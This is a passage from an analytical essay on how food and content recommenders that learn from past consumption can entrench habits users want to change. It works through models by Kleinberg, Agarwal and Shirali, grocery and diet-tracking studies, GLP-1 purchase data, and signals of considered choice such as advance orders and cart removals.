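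Bernheim and Rangel leave room for paternalism when an illness such as dementia makes nearly all of a person's choices unreliable. They suggest relying on the choices of similar people whose decision-making is unimpaired. Someone might extend this to severe eating disorders, but whether it applies is a clinical judgment that an assistant can't make from a grocery order. It would be more honest for the assistant to refuse to help with dangerous food restriction because it is dangerous than to claim that the user secretly wants to eat.

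### A test for a habit the user wants to change

To judge whether a system has entrenched a habit, researchers need to know whether the user wants to change it. No single choice settles that, but a workable test can combine what survives from these arguments. A habit is one the user wants to change if it meets four conditions:

1. The user can name both the behavior and the change they want. "Biscuits in front of the television only on weekends" is specific enough, while "eating better" isn't.
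2. The user wants the change when they are calm, fed and not regretting a recent lapse, and when they have considered what they would lose as well as what they would gain.
3. They give the same answer when someone asks again a few weeks later.
4. They would still want the change if nobody else would ever know about it.

The test doesn't require the user to want the change while the biscuits are in front of them, because hardly any tempting habit would then qualify. It also doesn't require any success so far, since someone who has eaten biscuits every night for a year can still want to stop. Someone who turns down a commitment device may also want to stop and only dislike being locked in.

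A person who enjoys a nightly biscuit and is content with it has no conflicting preferences to resolve, however unhealthy the biscuit is. The same is true of someone who swears off biscuits on January 2 and no longer cares in February. Researchers should count people who keep changing their minds as undecided, instead of assigning them to whichever side they took last. Someone who would like fresh fish but can't afford it wants a better option, and may have no habit to change.

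The fourth condition is the hardest to check, because people may not know what they would want without an audience. A person with anorexia could also meet all four conditions, so an assistant needs a separate safety rule for wishes that would endanger the user's health.

Passing the test doesn't give an assistant permission to act. A user may sincerely want to give up biscuits and still want the shopping app to deliver whatever they order. Researchers should therefore record separately whether the user wants to change the habit and whether they want the assistant's help.

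## When learning from consumption entrenches a habit

A preference learner entrenches a habit when it makes the habit stronger or harder to break, even though the user, on reflection, wants to change it. For example, someone may have wanted for months to eat biscuits only on weekends. Their shopping app has two years of receipts with biscuits on nearly all of them, so it puts biscuits at the top of every suggested order, which may entrench the habit.

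The four conditions above help establish whether the user wants to change. Showing that the app is responsible requires comparing what the user ate with what they would have eaten without the app, or with one that ignored their history. If someone wants to stop buying biscuits but would buy them every week anyway, the app hasn't entrenched the habit. An app that gets a contented biscuit eater to buy more may be doing harm, but it isn't entrenching a habit the user wants to change.

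### More pastries and fewer alternatives

The simplest way to strengthen a habit is to offer the habitual food more often. *Functional Misalignment in Human-AI Interactions on Digital Platforms* (Lerman, 2026) describes how this kind of reinforcement happens on social media. An algorithm learns from people's behavior and decides what they see, and what they see affects their behavior. Lerman adds that quick, impulsive reactions are more frequent and more alike across people than considered ones, so algorithms learn them more easily. The argument is conceptual and doesn't concern food, but the same loop can arise wherever a system both learns from people's choices and decides what to offer them.

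To see how large the effect can be, suppose an app plans meals for the pastry eater. It offers both fruit and a pastry at half of meals, and only fruit at the rest. When offered a pastry, the user takes it 73% of the time. The app treats this as a preference for pastries, so after each round of meals it adds a pastry to a fifth of the remaining fruit-only meals.

| Round | Meals with a pastry on offer | Pastry taken when on offer | Meals at which the user eats a pastry |
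|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 50% | 73% | 37% |
| 1 | 60% | 73% | 44% |
| 2 | 68% | 73% | 50% |
| 3 | 74% | 73% | 54% |
| 4 | 80% | 73% | 58% |
| 5 | 84% | 73% | 61% |

The user's tastes never change, but a count of meals would suggest a growing preference for pastries. A learner that tracked what it had offered would avoid that mistake, because the share in the third column stays at 73%. But it would still rate pastries above fruit, which would be a reason to offer more of them.

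If we count later feelings in full, a pastry is worth 1 to this person and fruit is worth 3, so the average value of a meal falls from about 2.3 to 1.8 over the five rounds. If we instead measure how much the foods attract the person at the table (3.5 for a pastry and 2.5 for fruit), the average rises from 2.9 to 3.1. A developer who relied on the second measure would think the app was improving.

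The extra offers also cancel out much of the user's effort to change. Suppose the user halves how often they accept an offered pastry. They would go from eating one at 37% of meals to 18% if pastries were offered at half of meals, but would still eat one at 31% of meals if pastries were offered at 84%.

An app can also strengthen a habit by showing fewer alternatives. The 73% figure applies when fruit is the only other option. If there were three alternatives, each as attractive as the fruit, the exponential choice rule would put the pastry's share at 48%. An app that dropped two of them because the user seldom picked them would raise the share to 73% without showing the pastry any more often. The effect would be smaller if the alternatives were similar, since a second kind of apple would mostly be chosen in place of the first. The app would also get no more data on the foods it had dropped,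 so it couldn't detect that the user had begun to like one of them.

Longer menus aren't always better because, as Kleinberg and colleagues point out, every option is another chance to catch someone's impulsive attention. If each option independently has a 20% chance of doing so, there is a 67% chance that at least one of five will. Adding four kinds of cake to a menu of pastry and fruit would do little to help someone who wants to eat less cake.

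### Repetition and old data

If the app went back to offering pastries at half of meals, the user in the example would immediately go back to eating them at 37% of meals. Habit formation could make the change last longer, because a stronger habit multiplies an option's weight in McIntosh and colleagues' formula.

Suppose the five rounds doubled the pastry's habit weight. The user would then take it 84% of the time instead of 73%, and would eat one at 71% of meals. Returning to the original menu would lower this to 42%, still above the initial 37%. The doubling is an assumption, and researchers would have to measure how much an app's suggestions strengthen habits.

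Old data can also hide a change a user has already made. Suppose an app has recorded 100 choices between pastries and fruit, 73 of them pastries, and the user then starts taking pastries only 27% of the time. After 20 more choices, pastries still make up 65% of the total, and their share falls to half only 100 choices after the change. Until then, an app that recommends whatever the user has chosen most often will keep recommending pastries to someone who now usually picks fruit.

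Giving recent choices more weight helps a learner adapt to a change of diet. In *Characterizing and Predicting Repeat Food Consumption Behavior for Just-in-Time Interventions*, Liu, Lee and colleagues (2019) predicted what people would eat the next day. Their most accurate method gave each day, on average, about 81% of the weight of the day after it. With one choice a day, a learner that used this weighting would typically estimate the pastry's share at below half by the fourth day of the new diet. But its estimate would be about as noisy as one based on ten choices, so a week's holiday could easily look like a change of diet.

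Developers may see little reason to accept that noise, because most people's shopping changes slowly. *Uncovering food purchase behaviors and their shifts using Hidden Markov Modeling* sorted the monthly purchases of 29,245 Finnish loyalty-card holders into nine patterns, such as "home cook" and "beer, sweets, and treats". The probability of moving from one pattern to another in a given month was below 5%, and most moves were between similar patterns. A system that predicts no change from month to month will usually be right, and it will be wrong mainly about the few people who are changing, who have little effect on its average accuracy.

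### Long sessions of little value

The pastry app offers too many pastries because it misreads individual choices. Kleinberg and colleagues model a related problem, in which a person keeps consuming after they want to stop. Their user scrolls through posts or videos one at a time, the way a party guest eats chips. The platform's sole aim is the user's welfare, but it can observe only how long the user stays.

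As in other two-system models, an impulsive system 1 and a forward-looking system 2 share control. Four numbers describe the session:

- *v* is the average value of an item to system 2 while it still wants more.
- *W* is the value of whatever else the person could do in the time one item takes.
- *q* is the probability, after each item, that system 2 still wants to continue.
- *p* is the probability that an item appeals to system 1, in which case the person goes straight on to the next one.

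Kleinberg and colleagues call *p* the "moreishness" of the content. At first, system 2 wants to be there. This lasts for 1/(1 − q) items on average, and each item brings a net gain of v − W. Then system 2 wants to leave, but the person keeps going until an item fails to appeal to system 1. That takes another p/(1 − p) items on average, and each one costs W because the person gets nothing from it and could have been doing something else. The expected value S and expected length T of a session are therefore

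S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

System 2 anticipates all this before starting. The person takes part only if the expected gain covers the expected cost of staying too long:

(v − W)/(1 − q) ≥ pW/(1 − p)

Suppose v is 2, W is 1 and q is 0.8, so that system 2 wants five items on average. The outcome then depends on how moreish the content is.

| Moreishness (p) | Unwanted items | Total items | Value of the session |
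|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 3 | 8 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 0.833 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.85 | – | 0 | 0 (the person stays away) |

If a platform made its content steadily more moreish, sessions would double in length and then stop altogether. Kleinberg and colleagues compare this to quitting "cold turkey", and note that people who announce they are deleting an account are often its heaviest users. They prove that when only moreishness varies, the content that produces the longest sessions has zero value to the user.

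The platform couldn't detect the problem from session length alone. If p were 0 and q rose to 0.9, the average session would also last ten items, but it would be worth 10 instead of 0.

Sudden quitting is a less reliable warning for a grocery app. People have to buy food somewhere, and an app that saves them an hour a week may be worth keeping even if its biscuit suggestions harm them. The model also assumes that people correctly estimate the value of a visit. Someone who always expects to stop after one episode or one biscuit could keep coming back to something that makes them worse off.

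### When more engagement means more welfare

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that if the content with the longest sessions isn't the best for the user, it must be more moreish than the best content or keep system 2 interested for longer while giving it less per item. A recipe spread over ten videos when one would do is an example of the second. With p at 0 and W at 1 per item, ten items with an average value of 1.3 are worth 3 in total after subtracting W, while five items with an average value of 2 are worth 5, so the longer session is worse even though the user hasn't lost control.

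They also show when a platform can safely aim for longer sessions. Suppose p never exceeds a small limit *a*, and the average value of an item is always within *b* of some figure v₀. Compared with the best available content, the content with the longest sessions then costs the user at most

2bT + a(v₀ + b)/(1 − a)

where T is the length of a session with the best content. If v₀ is 2, a is 0.05, b is 0.1 and T is 5, the loss is at most 1.1 out of about 5. Raising the limit on moreishness to 0.5 raises the possible loss to 3.1. Kleinberg and colleagues compare content that meets these conditions to salad, which a host can safely refill whenever the bowl is empty.

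Moreish content isn't necessarily bad, because people may also value it more. If v in the example were 2 + p, the user would gain most at a p of about 0.55, where a session is worth 6.5, compared with 5 for content with no moreishness. So a meal planner that removed every tempting dish could serve its users badly. But a platform that aimed for the longest sessions would raise p to about 0.9, where the user consumes 14 or 15 items and gains nothing.

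A platform needs other data to find out which kind of content it has. It can survey some users after their sessions, because in the model, satisfaction eventually falls as sessions get longer if p is greater than q, and eventually rises if q is greater than p. The platform can also count its users, since longer sessions among fewer people suggest that the content is moreish. Or it can suggest a break and see who leaves. A grocery app could similarly stop adding biscuits to the cart automatically and see which customers still add them.

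The model explains how a well-meaning system can increase unwanted consumption, but it doesn't by itself explain entrenchment, because it treats users as static. In the model, a person who quits is no more drawn to the content than they were on their first visit. Kleinberg and colleagues leave habit formation to future work.

### What food recommenders learn to repeat

Studies of real food data show that systems can predict well mainly by repeating what people already eat. Liu and colleagues used food diaries from 7,721 users of MyFitnessPal, a diet-tracking app. They trained eight methods on a week of each person's diary and had each method suggest five foods for a later day. The best method's suggestions covered 39% of what people ate, while simply listing each person's most frequent foods covered 37%.

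On an average test day, people ate about five foods, and between three and four of them hadn't appeared in their diary during the training week. The method with the best overall accuracy covered less than 0.5% of these new foods with its top three suggestions of new foods. Another method covered 3.5%, but its overall accuracy was less than half as high. A developer who chose by overall accuracy would therefore pick a method that hardly ever suggests the right new food.

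Predictions were also better when people's eating was more repetitive. The best method scored 17% higher on weekdays than on weekends, and its breakfast score was more than two and a half times its dinner score. Liu and colleagues worry that people with more varied diets would benefit less from such a system. Someone who wants to break a strong habit might have the opposite problem, since the system would predict the habit very well.

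None of the people in the study saw the suggestions, so the study can't show whether the suggestions would have changed what they ate. Many of the app's users were dieting, so some of their repetition was probably deliberate. Liu and colleagues want to use the predictions to suggest healthier substitutes for foods that people often repeat.

Grocery data show a similar pattern. *A Next Basket Recommendation Reality Check* (2021) compared ten methods of predicting a customer's next order. In data from Instacart, an American grocery delivery service, 60% of the items in real baskets were ones the customer had bought before. The more accurate methods suggested almost only repeats, which accounted for over 97% of their performance. Repeats are easier to predict because there are fewer candidates. According to *Information Discovery in e-Commerce* (2024), a customer's previous purchases usually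 number in the low hundreds, while a grocer may sell more than 50,000 products the customer has never bought.

A developer who looks only at average accuracy can miss how badly a system serves people who are trying new things. In another grocery dataset, 31% of customers had a final basket in which at most 20% of the items were repeat purchases. These customers contributed only 3 to 5% of the average accuracy of the repeat-based methods. Someone who had just started a new diet could belong to this group for several weeks.

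More recent systems still learn mainly from past purchases. *T-REX* (2026) predicts which categories of groceries a customer will buy, and its top ten suggestions covered over 90% of the median customer's basket. *Beyond Ranking Accuracy* (2026) tests language models on predicting which products a customer will buy again. The models receive figures such as how often the customer has bought each product, how recently, and in how many consecutive orders. If a customer has bought biscuits in many consecutive orders, these figures are the same whether the customer is happy with the habit or trying to break it.

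Some systems allow for change. *Time-Interval-Aware Disentangled Expert Modeling for Next-Basket Recommendation* (2026) models habits and exploration separately. In its Amazon grocery data, the share of repeat purchases rises as customers form habits and later falls, possibly because their interests drift. A model built to treat habits as only growing stronger would miss the decline.

Accuracy is also a poor indicator of how healthy a recommender's suggestions are. Of the 25 food recommenders that Trattner and Elsweiler tabulated in 2017, only about a quarter took nutrition into account. That figure describes how researchers designed the systems, not how healthy the suggestions were. Even an audit of the suggestions' healthiness couldn't detect entrenchment without data on what users wanted. A recommender that suggested cake to people content to eat it would do badly in the audit without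 entrenching anything. One that kept suggesting the same low-fat ready meals to someone who wanted to learn to cook might do well while entrenching a habit that person wanted to change.

### Reorder lists and prefilled carts

The best field evidence on repetition comes from comparing online and in-store shopping. In *Browsing the aisles or browsing the app?*, Chintala, Liaukonyte and Yang (2023) analyzed about two million store trips and Instacart orders. A household's successive baskets from the same retailer had twice as many items in common when it ordered through Instacart as when it shopped in person. The online baskets were also less varied.

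The effect on diet was mixed. Instacart baskets had 13% fewer fresh vegetables, but also 5 to 7% fewer impulse purchases such as candy, desserts and savory snacks. Households didn't make up for these differences on other trips. Shopping from a list may protect people from temptations in the aisle but also make them less likely to notice fresh vegetables. The study doesn't separate the effect of reorder lists from that of other features of online shopping, and it didn't measure which habits people wanted to change.

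*Aisles of the Future*, an engineering article about one retailer's website, comes closer to isolating the effect of reorder lists. When the retailer added a "buy it again" list, customers put up to 2% more items in their carts and looked at fewer products. The article takes this as a sign that the list helped customers, and it may well have, but entrenchment would produce the same pattern. The retailer was evaluating its own product, and the article doesn't break the results down by food or by what customers intended.

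Companies can also have a financial reason to encourage repetition. Instacart sells brands advertising space in its "buy it again" lists so that the brands "stay top of mind" with existing customers. It estimates that 50 to 60% of purchases come from browsing, discovery features and these lists combined, but doesn't give a figure for the lists alone.

Prefilled carts can also help people change what they buy. In a pilot experiment described in University at Buffalo's *Study* (2025), researchers sent healthy recipes to 69 families with young children and loaded the ingredients into the Instacart carts of half of them. The families paid for their own groceries and could remove anything they didn't want. Those with prefilled carts improved the nutritional quality of their purchases significantly more than those who received only the recipes.

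This experiment is evidence that what an app puts in the cart affects what people buy. The effect probably isn't limited to vegetables, so a cart filled from old receipts could plausibly keep a family on its old diet, though the experiment didn't test this. It was also small, lasted only four weeks and had Instacart's support, and the researchers have not yet studied the effects on what families eat.

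### When past baskets stop describing the person

GLP-1 drugs such as Ozempic and Wegovy reduce appetite, so they can make a person's food purchase history out of date within weeks. *GLP-1 for weight loss exceeds use for diabetes management* (Inklebarger, 2026) reports that 22% of American households include a user, according to the market-research company Numerator. About 11% of households use the drugs only for weight loss. For these users, starting the drug is itself evidence that they want to change how they eat.

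Household purchases fall after someone starts taking a GLP-1 drug. CED Clinic's *The No-Hunger Games* summarizes a 2026 study by Hristakeva, Liaukonyte and Feler that compared 2,602 American households that started using them with similar households that didn't. Grocery spending fell by 5.3%, and spending on savory snacks fell by 10.1%. In Britain, households bought 415 million fewer food items in the year after a member started taking the drugs, according to Business Standard's *Weight-loss drugs cut UK grocery spending by £1 billion, study finds* (2026).

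The mix of foods may change less than the amount. Sørensen, Møller and colleagues (2026), in *Consumer Food Purchases After Glucagon-Like Peptide-1 Receptor Agonist Initiation*, studied supermarket receipts from 293 Danes who started the drugs and 884 similar people who didn't. Among those who started, the average energy content of purchases fell by 1%, from 209.4 to 207.3 kilocalories per 100 grams. Sugar fell by about 4%, protein rose by about 5%, and purchases shifted away from ultraprocessed foods. Sørensen and colleagues call the changes modest for individuals and note that some may reflect a broader attempt to lose weight rather than the drug.

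An app that kept using last year's receipts would therefore be only slightly wrong about the average household's shopping. For example, it would suggest about 11% more savory snacks than an American household now buys. The error could be much larger for the person taking the drug, because the rest of the household may be eating as before. If two people shared snacks equally and one cut back by 20% while the other didn't change, household purchases would fall by only 10%.

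Deleting the old data wouldn't be a good solution either. Households that stopped taking the drugs went back to baskets that were slightly less healthy than before they started. Their old receipts then described their purchases fairly well again, though perhaps not what they wanted. A learner could keep both periods as separate states, but it would still need to find out which one the user hoped to stay in.

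None of these studies tested how an app's suggestions affected people on the drugs. A reorder list full of crisps might slow their change of diet, or they might ignore the list because they were no longer hungry.

### The missing field study

None of the food studies discussed here measured whether a system entrenched a habit that its users wanted to change. Together they make entrenchment plausible, because systems favor repeats, and suggestions can change what people buy. But they don't show how often entrenchment happens or how strong it is.

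A direct test would ask a grocery app's customers which habits they want to change, then ask again a few weeks later. Researchers would randomly choose half of those who want to cut down on, say, biscuits to get the usual suggestions based on their history. The other half would get the same suggestions without biscuits. After several months, everyone would get the same neutral list. If the first group bought more biscuits while the lists differed, the suggestions would have strengthened the habit. If the difference continued afterward, the suggestions would also have made the habit harder to break.

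The researchers would need to log everything the app displayed to separate the effect of seeing biscuits from the effect of seeing fewer alternatives. They would also need some record of what people ate, because customers might buy biscuits elsewhere. The study would have to be large: if the usual suggestions raised the share of customers who bought biscuits in a given week from 50% to 52%, reliably detecting the difference would take about 10,000 people in each group. A large grocery company could run such a test fairly easily, but a university pilot with 69 families would be too small.

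### When repetition serves the user

Most repeated purchases are probably harmless. A customer who buys milk every week wants a reminder when it runs out, and would gain little from more adventurous suggestions. Someone content with a nightly biscuit is also well served by a list that includes biscuits. Repetition is safest when the alternatives have similar later effects, as with two kinds of bread, because present bias doesn't distort those choices.

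Repetition can also help users build habits they want. The University at Buffalo suggests that families use Instacart's "Buy It Again" feature to reorder healthy ingredients they have enjoyed. Someone who means to cook vegetables four nights a week might benefit from a cart that contains them by default, since they would no longer have to choose them each time they shop. Reordering familiar food also reduces the risk of buying something nobody in the house will eat, which matters most to people with little money to spare.

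Repetition keeps serving the user only if the app can detect when what they want changes. The app should give less weight to old purchases, keep showing some realistic alternatives, and not count a product as a new choice when the app added it to the cart and the user merely left it there. Users also need an easy way to remove an item permanently. These precautions do little harm when the user is happy with their habits, because a person who wants the same bread every week will keep choosing it.

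A user's approval doesn't make it safe to reinforce a dangerous habit. Lerman cites evidence from short-video platforms that recommenders show people at risk of eating disorders more content about extreme dieting. A meal planner that learned from a record of very small meals could also suggest more of them. If the user welcomed these suggestions, they wouldn't count as entrenchment, but the separate safety rule for dangerous wishes would still apply.

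## Behavior that reflects considered choice

A preference learner can give some actions more weight than others. Someone who orders fruit on Monday to eat on Friday has probably thought about the choice more than someone who takes a pastry from the table. If a system could identify the more considered actions, it could give less weight to those driven by temptation while keeping the advantages of behavioral data, which is plentiful and hard to fake.

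Most research on this idea concerns online platforms, which record every visit and click. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) summarizes a workshop with experts from seven large platforms. They reported that actions that take effort or show clear intent, such as bookmarking a post or following its author, tend to matter more for long-term user retention than quick reactions do. *Long-term User Engagement Optimization through Model-agnostic Downstream Rewards Learning* (2026) similarly found that saving content was associated with occasional users becoming regular ones. Several shallower signals became negative predictors once the analysis accounted for how much content people had seen.

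### Return visits

In Kleinberg and colleagues' model of scrolling, users either keep coming or quit altogether. In *System-2 Recommenders*, Agarwal, Usunier and colleagues instead assume that people gradually return more or less often depending on how much they get from their visits. Useful content should keep bringing people back for much longer than moreish content does. The time someone spends on a visit may reflect either impulse or value, so the method estimates what the user wants only from the timing of visits.

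The model is a Hawkes process, in which each event temporarily makes further events more likely, as an earthquake does with aftershocks. The rate of visits at any moment is

μ + Σ [α₁β₁ · exp(−β₁s) + α₂β₂ · exp(−β₂s)]

The sum runs over all past visits, and *s* is the time since each one. The base rate μ covers visits that no earlier visit prompted. Each visit leads to an average of α₁ further visits through its impulsive effect, which fades at rate β₁, and another α₂ through its lasting value, which fades at the slower rate β₂.

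Suppose a cooking app shows cake-decorating clips and cooking lessons to a user who wants to learn to cook but finds the clips hard to resist. Time is measured in weeks, with β₁ = 4 and β₂ = 1, so the impulsive effect lasts a little under two days on average and the other lasts a week.

| Video | α₁ (impulse) | α₂ (lasting value) | Extra visits within a day | Extra visits after a week |
|---|---|---|---|---|
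| Cake clips | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.19 | 0.04 |
| Cooking lessons | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.10 | 0.15 |

Each kind of video directly prompts 0.5 extra visits in total, so counting all return visits wouldn't distinguish the clips from the lessons, but looking at the later visits would. A system that counted only next-day visits would rate the clips about twice as highly as the lessons.

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with enough visits, a learner can recover both effects and the rates at which they fade. The proof requires that the two rates differ, that the user sees a varied mix of content, and that what the app shows doesn't depend on when the user visited before. Many real recommenders would violate the last condition because they respond to each user's history.

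In simulations, recommendations that used only the estimated lasting effect gave the user the highest value possible in the model. Recommendations that used both effects together, as a stand-in for engagement, gave about half as much even when impulse and value conflicted only slightly. But the learner could barely separate the two effects when they faded at the same rate. The experiment on fading rates also used about a million visits by one simulated user. Someone who opened an app ten times a day would need about 280 years to make that many visits. Pooling similar users, as Agarwal and colleagues suggest, would help.

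### When people return out of habit

The proof shows that a learner can separate a fast effect from a slow one. Treating the slow effect as "value" is an assumption, and Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that they leave out long-term addiction. If cake clips also built a slowly fading habit that prompted another 0.3 visits, the model would rate them as highly as the lessons. It would rate a nightly biscuit habit that has lasted for years even higher.

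Habitual returns seem to be common. In an experiment with about 2,000 American adults (summarized in a 2026 policy brief by Allcott and colleagues), *Digital Addiction* (Allcott, Gentzkow and Song, 2021) found that temporary payments for using social media less had lasting effects, which suggests that use is habit-forming. The paper estimates that self-control problems cause 31% of social media use. That estimate doesn't separate opening an app from staying too long. But *Before You Scroll Again* (2026) cites a finding that more than half of social media sessions conflict with other important goals, so opening an app is often not a considered choice.

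A platform that aimed for return visits could also get better at sustaining a habit. *Unveiling and Simulating Short-Video Addiction Behaviors via Economic Addiction Theory* (2026) identifies similar content as a main cause of viewer fatigue. Its simulator of addictive viewing can help platforms find ways to reduce addiction, but the paper notes that it could also help them schedule content so that people keep coming back without burning out.

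Long-run behavior sometimes corrects a misleading first impression. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in which Facebook sent only the most relevant notifications. People at first spent less time on the platform, but after a year they spent more than the comparison group. In another experiment, Facebook removed some of its penalties for low-quality content such as clickbait, and activity was higher after one month but lower after two years.

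Such reversals seem to be uncommon. In 200 experiments at Netflix, the results after two weeks and after two months supported the same decision 95% of the time. This agreement is reassuring if both results reflect value, but a habit would also raise both. The comparison was also too short to detect a change that takes a year. Return visits therefore help identify content that people tire of, but do little to identify content that they can't give up.

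### Steering an engagement-maximizing system

Users may be able to correct a system by refusing some of what it offers. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) models this as a game. A user's reflective system 2 decides whether to watch a recommended video, and the impulsive system 1 decides for how long. Users choose a strategy first. The platform then recommends whatever it expects to produce the most viewing, and updates its guess about each user from what they agree to watch.

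In the cooking app, suppose the two kinds of video have these values for the user:

| Video | Reward to the user | Viewing time |
|---|---|---|
| Cake clips | 4 | 10 minutes |
| Cooking lessons | 5 | 5 minutes |

The app gets more viewing from cake clips, and many of its other users like them best, so it recommends them first. If this user always watches, the app keeps recommending them. A user who refuses a clip gives up 4 units of reward but shows that they are not a cake fan, since fans never refuse. The app then switches to lessons.

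A user who watches every clip gets 4 units per recommendation. One who refuses the first clip gets nothing for it and 5 units for each lesson after that. Both have 20 units after five recommendations, and from the sixth onward the user who refused is ahead. Refusing is therefore worthwhile only for someone who looks more than five recommendations ahead. In general, the horizon has to exceed

r(lessons) / (r(lessons) − r(clips))

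where *r* is the reward. Shirali calls this required horizon the burden of alignment. A user with a shorter horizon keeps watching clips, and after 100 recommendations has 400 units instead of 495. If lessons were worth only 4.2, the required horizon would rise to 21, although the user would also lose less by never steering the app.

The burden depends on what other people watch. If lesson-seekers refused all cake clips and cake fans refused all lessons, recommending a lesson first would get 5 minutes of viewing from each lesson-seeker, and recommending a cake clip first would get 10 from each fan. Once lesson-seekers made up more than two-thirds of the audience, the app would start with lessons, and this user wouldn't have to give up anything.

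A signal that takes effort to send can shorten the required horizon. Suppose the app adds a button for showing disinterest, and clicking it takes the user 0.5 units of effort. The user can now click the button and still watch some clips, but they have to watch slightly less than half of those offered, because otherwise the app would still get more viewing from clips than from lessons. Being offered a clip is then worth about 2 − 0.5 = 1.5 units to the user instead of nothing, and the required horizon falls from 5 recommendations to 3.5.

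The click has to take some effort because anyone could easily send a signal that took none. But the click helps least against the strongest temptations. If clips held people for 50 minutes, the user could watch only about one in ten, and even an almost effortless click would shorten the horizon only from 5 to 4.6.

Shirali cites earlier evidence that people adapt their behavior to shape future recommendations, but hasn't tested this model on real users. The model also assumes that system 2 always controls whether people start watching, which is doubtful if more than half of social media sessions conflict with people's goals.

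### Signals that people already send

Many platforms have buttons such as "see less like this". Cunningham and colleagues report that on most platforms, at most a few percent of users use such controls, not counting the option to follow other accounts. Those few clicks can still be informative. At Facebook, negative reactions were only about 0.5% as common as positive ones, but when the company used them to predict which posts people would dislike, ratings of whether posts were worth users' time rose by 3.3%.

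Low use of controls is partly due to their design. One platform increased participation up to tenfold by making its controls easier to find. A user who doesn't click may therefore be satisfied with what they see, or may never have noticed the button.

A choice made at the start of a visit could be another signal that is easy to collect. In *SwitchTube*, Lukoff, Rao and colleagues (2023) built a YouTube app with a Focus mode, which opens with a search box, and an Explore mode, which opens with recommendations. In a three-week trial, 46 people spent one week with each mode and one with a version that let them switch. They felt more in control with the switchable version and found it more satisfying and better aligned with their goals.

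Switching back to Explore is easy, so the mode is a weak commitment, but it can still show what a person came to do. It also allows for intentions that change between visits. Someone might want a quick dinner recipe on Tuesday and an hour of cake decorating on Sunday. The participants had all said they wanted to change how they used YouTube, so other users might be less interested in switching. The study tested an interface, not whether a recommender could learn more from the mode people chose.

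### Inferring motives from many actions

In *Behavior Latticing*, Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026) try to infer what people want on reflection from the connections between their actions. They argue that an assistant that models only what people do will help them do more of it. For example, a student who uses ChatGPT for homework would get more help finishing assignments, even if they wanted to learn the subject.

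The software takes screenshots while a person uses a computer, and a language model turns them into short factual observations. A second model groups each day's observations that conflict or form a pattern, and proposes a motive that would explain them. One observation can support several explanations. The program repeats this step across days to help distinguish lasting motives from those that apply only to a particular day or setting. For example, someone who switches between three note-taking apps, spends an hour setting up keyboard shortcuts, and abandons a half-written outline may enjoy setting up productivity systems more than using them.

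Nine people let the software observe them for at least four days, then rated its statements and those of an earlier system that mainly described their behavior. On a scale from −3 to 3, the new statements averaged 1.17 for revealing something important about the person, compared with −0.37 for the earlier system's. For accuracy, the new statements averaged 1.30 and the earlier system's averaged 1.72. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the method adds depth without sacrificing accuracy, because this difference wasn't statistically significant, but the published figures are also compatible with a drop of up to about 0.9 points.

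Participants rated statements about their own motives, which makes this a better test than asking outside judges about an imaginary walker, as Evans and colleagues did. But people often recognize themselves in vague descriptions that would fit almost anyone. Showing participants some statements about other people would have tested for this.

In a second evaluation, 12 other people rated 140 actions that an AI agent proposed to take for them. Half the actions were based on the inferred motives and half on facts about the task. For a student who browsed social media when work felt difficult, the agent proposed splitting a report into small steps with scheduled breaks when it used motives, and an outline when it used task facts. Actions based on motives scored 4.60 out of 7 for addressing underlying needs, versus 3.84 for the others, and both kinds scored 4.87 for immediate usefulness. These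 ratings were mostly opinions about proposals, so they don't show whether the agent would have helped people change.

The method still needs assumptions about what people want, and it gets them from a language model, which has absorbed common ideas about motives and mistakes. These ideas can be wrong for a particular user. The software described one participant's time cooking with friends as a harmful distraction from his research. He agreed that the two competed for his time but not that this was a problem. Another participant found several statements skewed because the software had observed her only during spring break.

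More observations would help with the second error, but repetition alone can't distinguish a habit from a wish. *PersonaMem-v3* (2026), another system that infers preferences from many interactions, sets the threshold for a lasting preference at 20 pieces of explicit evidence or 50 pieces of implicit evidence. The person who takes a pastry 73 times in 100 would pass even the higher threshold. A system that looks for conflicts between actions is more likely to notice that the same person keeps searching for low-sugar recipes.

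### Considered choices about food

Orders placed days ahead are the closest equivalent in food to a considered choice. A learner that used only the pastry eater's advance orders would correctly rank fruit first. A grocery app could compare what a customer orders for tonight with what they order for later in the week, though the study of orders at an online grocer found only tiny differences by lead time. The app should also ignore standing orders that nobody has reviewed, because biscuits that arrive every Friday after the customer ticked a box two years ago are no more a considered choice than biscuits taken from the kitchen cupboard.

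Removing an item from a cart resembles Shirali's costly click, particularly when the app put the item there. Suppose that customers who want to eat fewer biscuits remove them from a prefilled cart 20% of the time, while customers happy with how many they eat remove them 2% of the time because they still have some at home. One removal makes the odds that a customer wants to cut down ten times higher. Leaving the biscuits in lowers those odds by only about 18%, so it would take about 11 such orders to cancel out one removal.

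Those percentages are invented, and an app would have to measure the real ones. A customer may also remove biscuits to save money or to make room for ice cream. The app could tell these cases apart by checking whether the customer removed other expensive items, added another treat, or bought the biscuits the next day.

People also make an effort to avoid temptation, as Beth did with her detour around the donut store. A shopper might walk past the nearest supermarket to a greengrocer, or pay for delivery to avoid the bakery aisle. The extra time and money indicate how much the shopper cares about avoiding temptation, as long as lower prices or better vegetables don't explain the choice.

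Someone who avoids donuts by taking a detour will have few of them in their purchase record, which can also mislead a learner. To find out what a customer likes, recommenders often suggest products the customer hasn't bought. They could therefore put donuts at the top of the list for someone who has worked hard to keep them out of the house.

Return visits are harder to use for food because people have to buy it somewhere. The model is hard to apply to individual foods because weekly receipts can't show an impulse that fades within a day. It also assumes that past events can only make new ones more likely, but someone who ate salmon last night is probably less likely to want it tonight. A recipe that someone cooks again after several months may be better evidence of lasting value, although people also return to comfort foods they would like to give up.

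### People who don't foresee their lapses

Some of these actions show what people want even if they don't expect to be tempted. A naive person orders fruit for Friday because they plan to eat it, so the order is still good evidence of what they want. But people take detours or ask for a product to be hidden only if they think they might otherwise give in.

A sophisticated person would gladly click a button to hide the pastry, just as they would lock in an order of fruit. A naive person would see even a nearly effortless click as a waste. Making the signal easier to send therefore doesn't help the system collect it from people who are completely naive.

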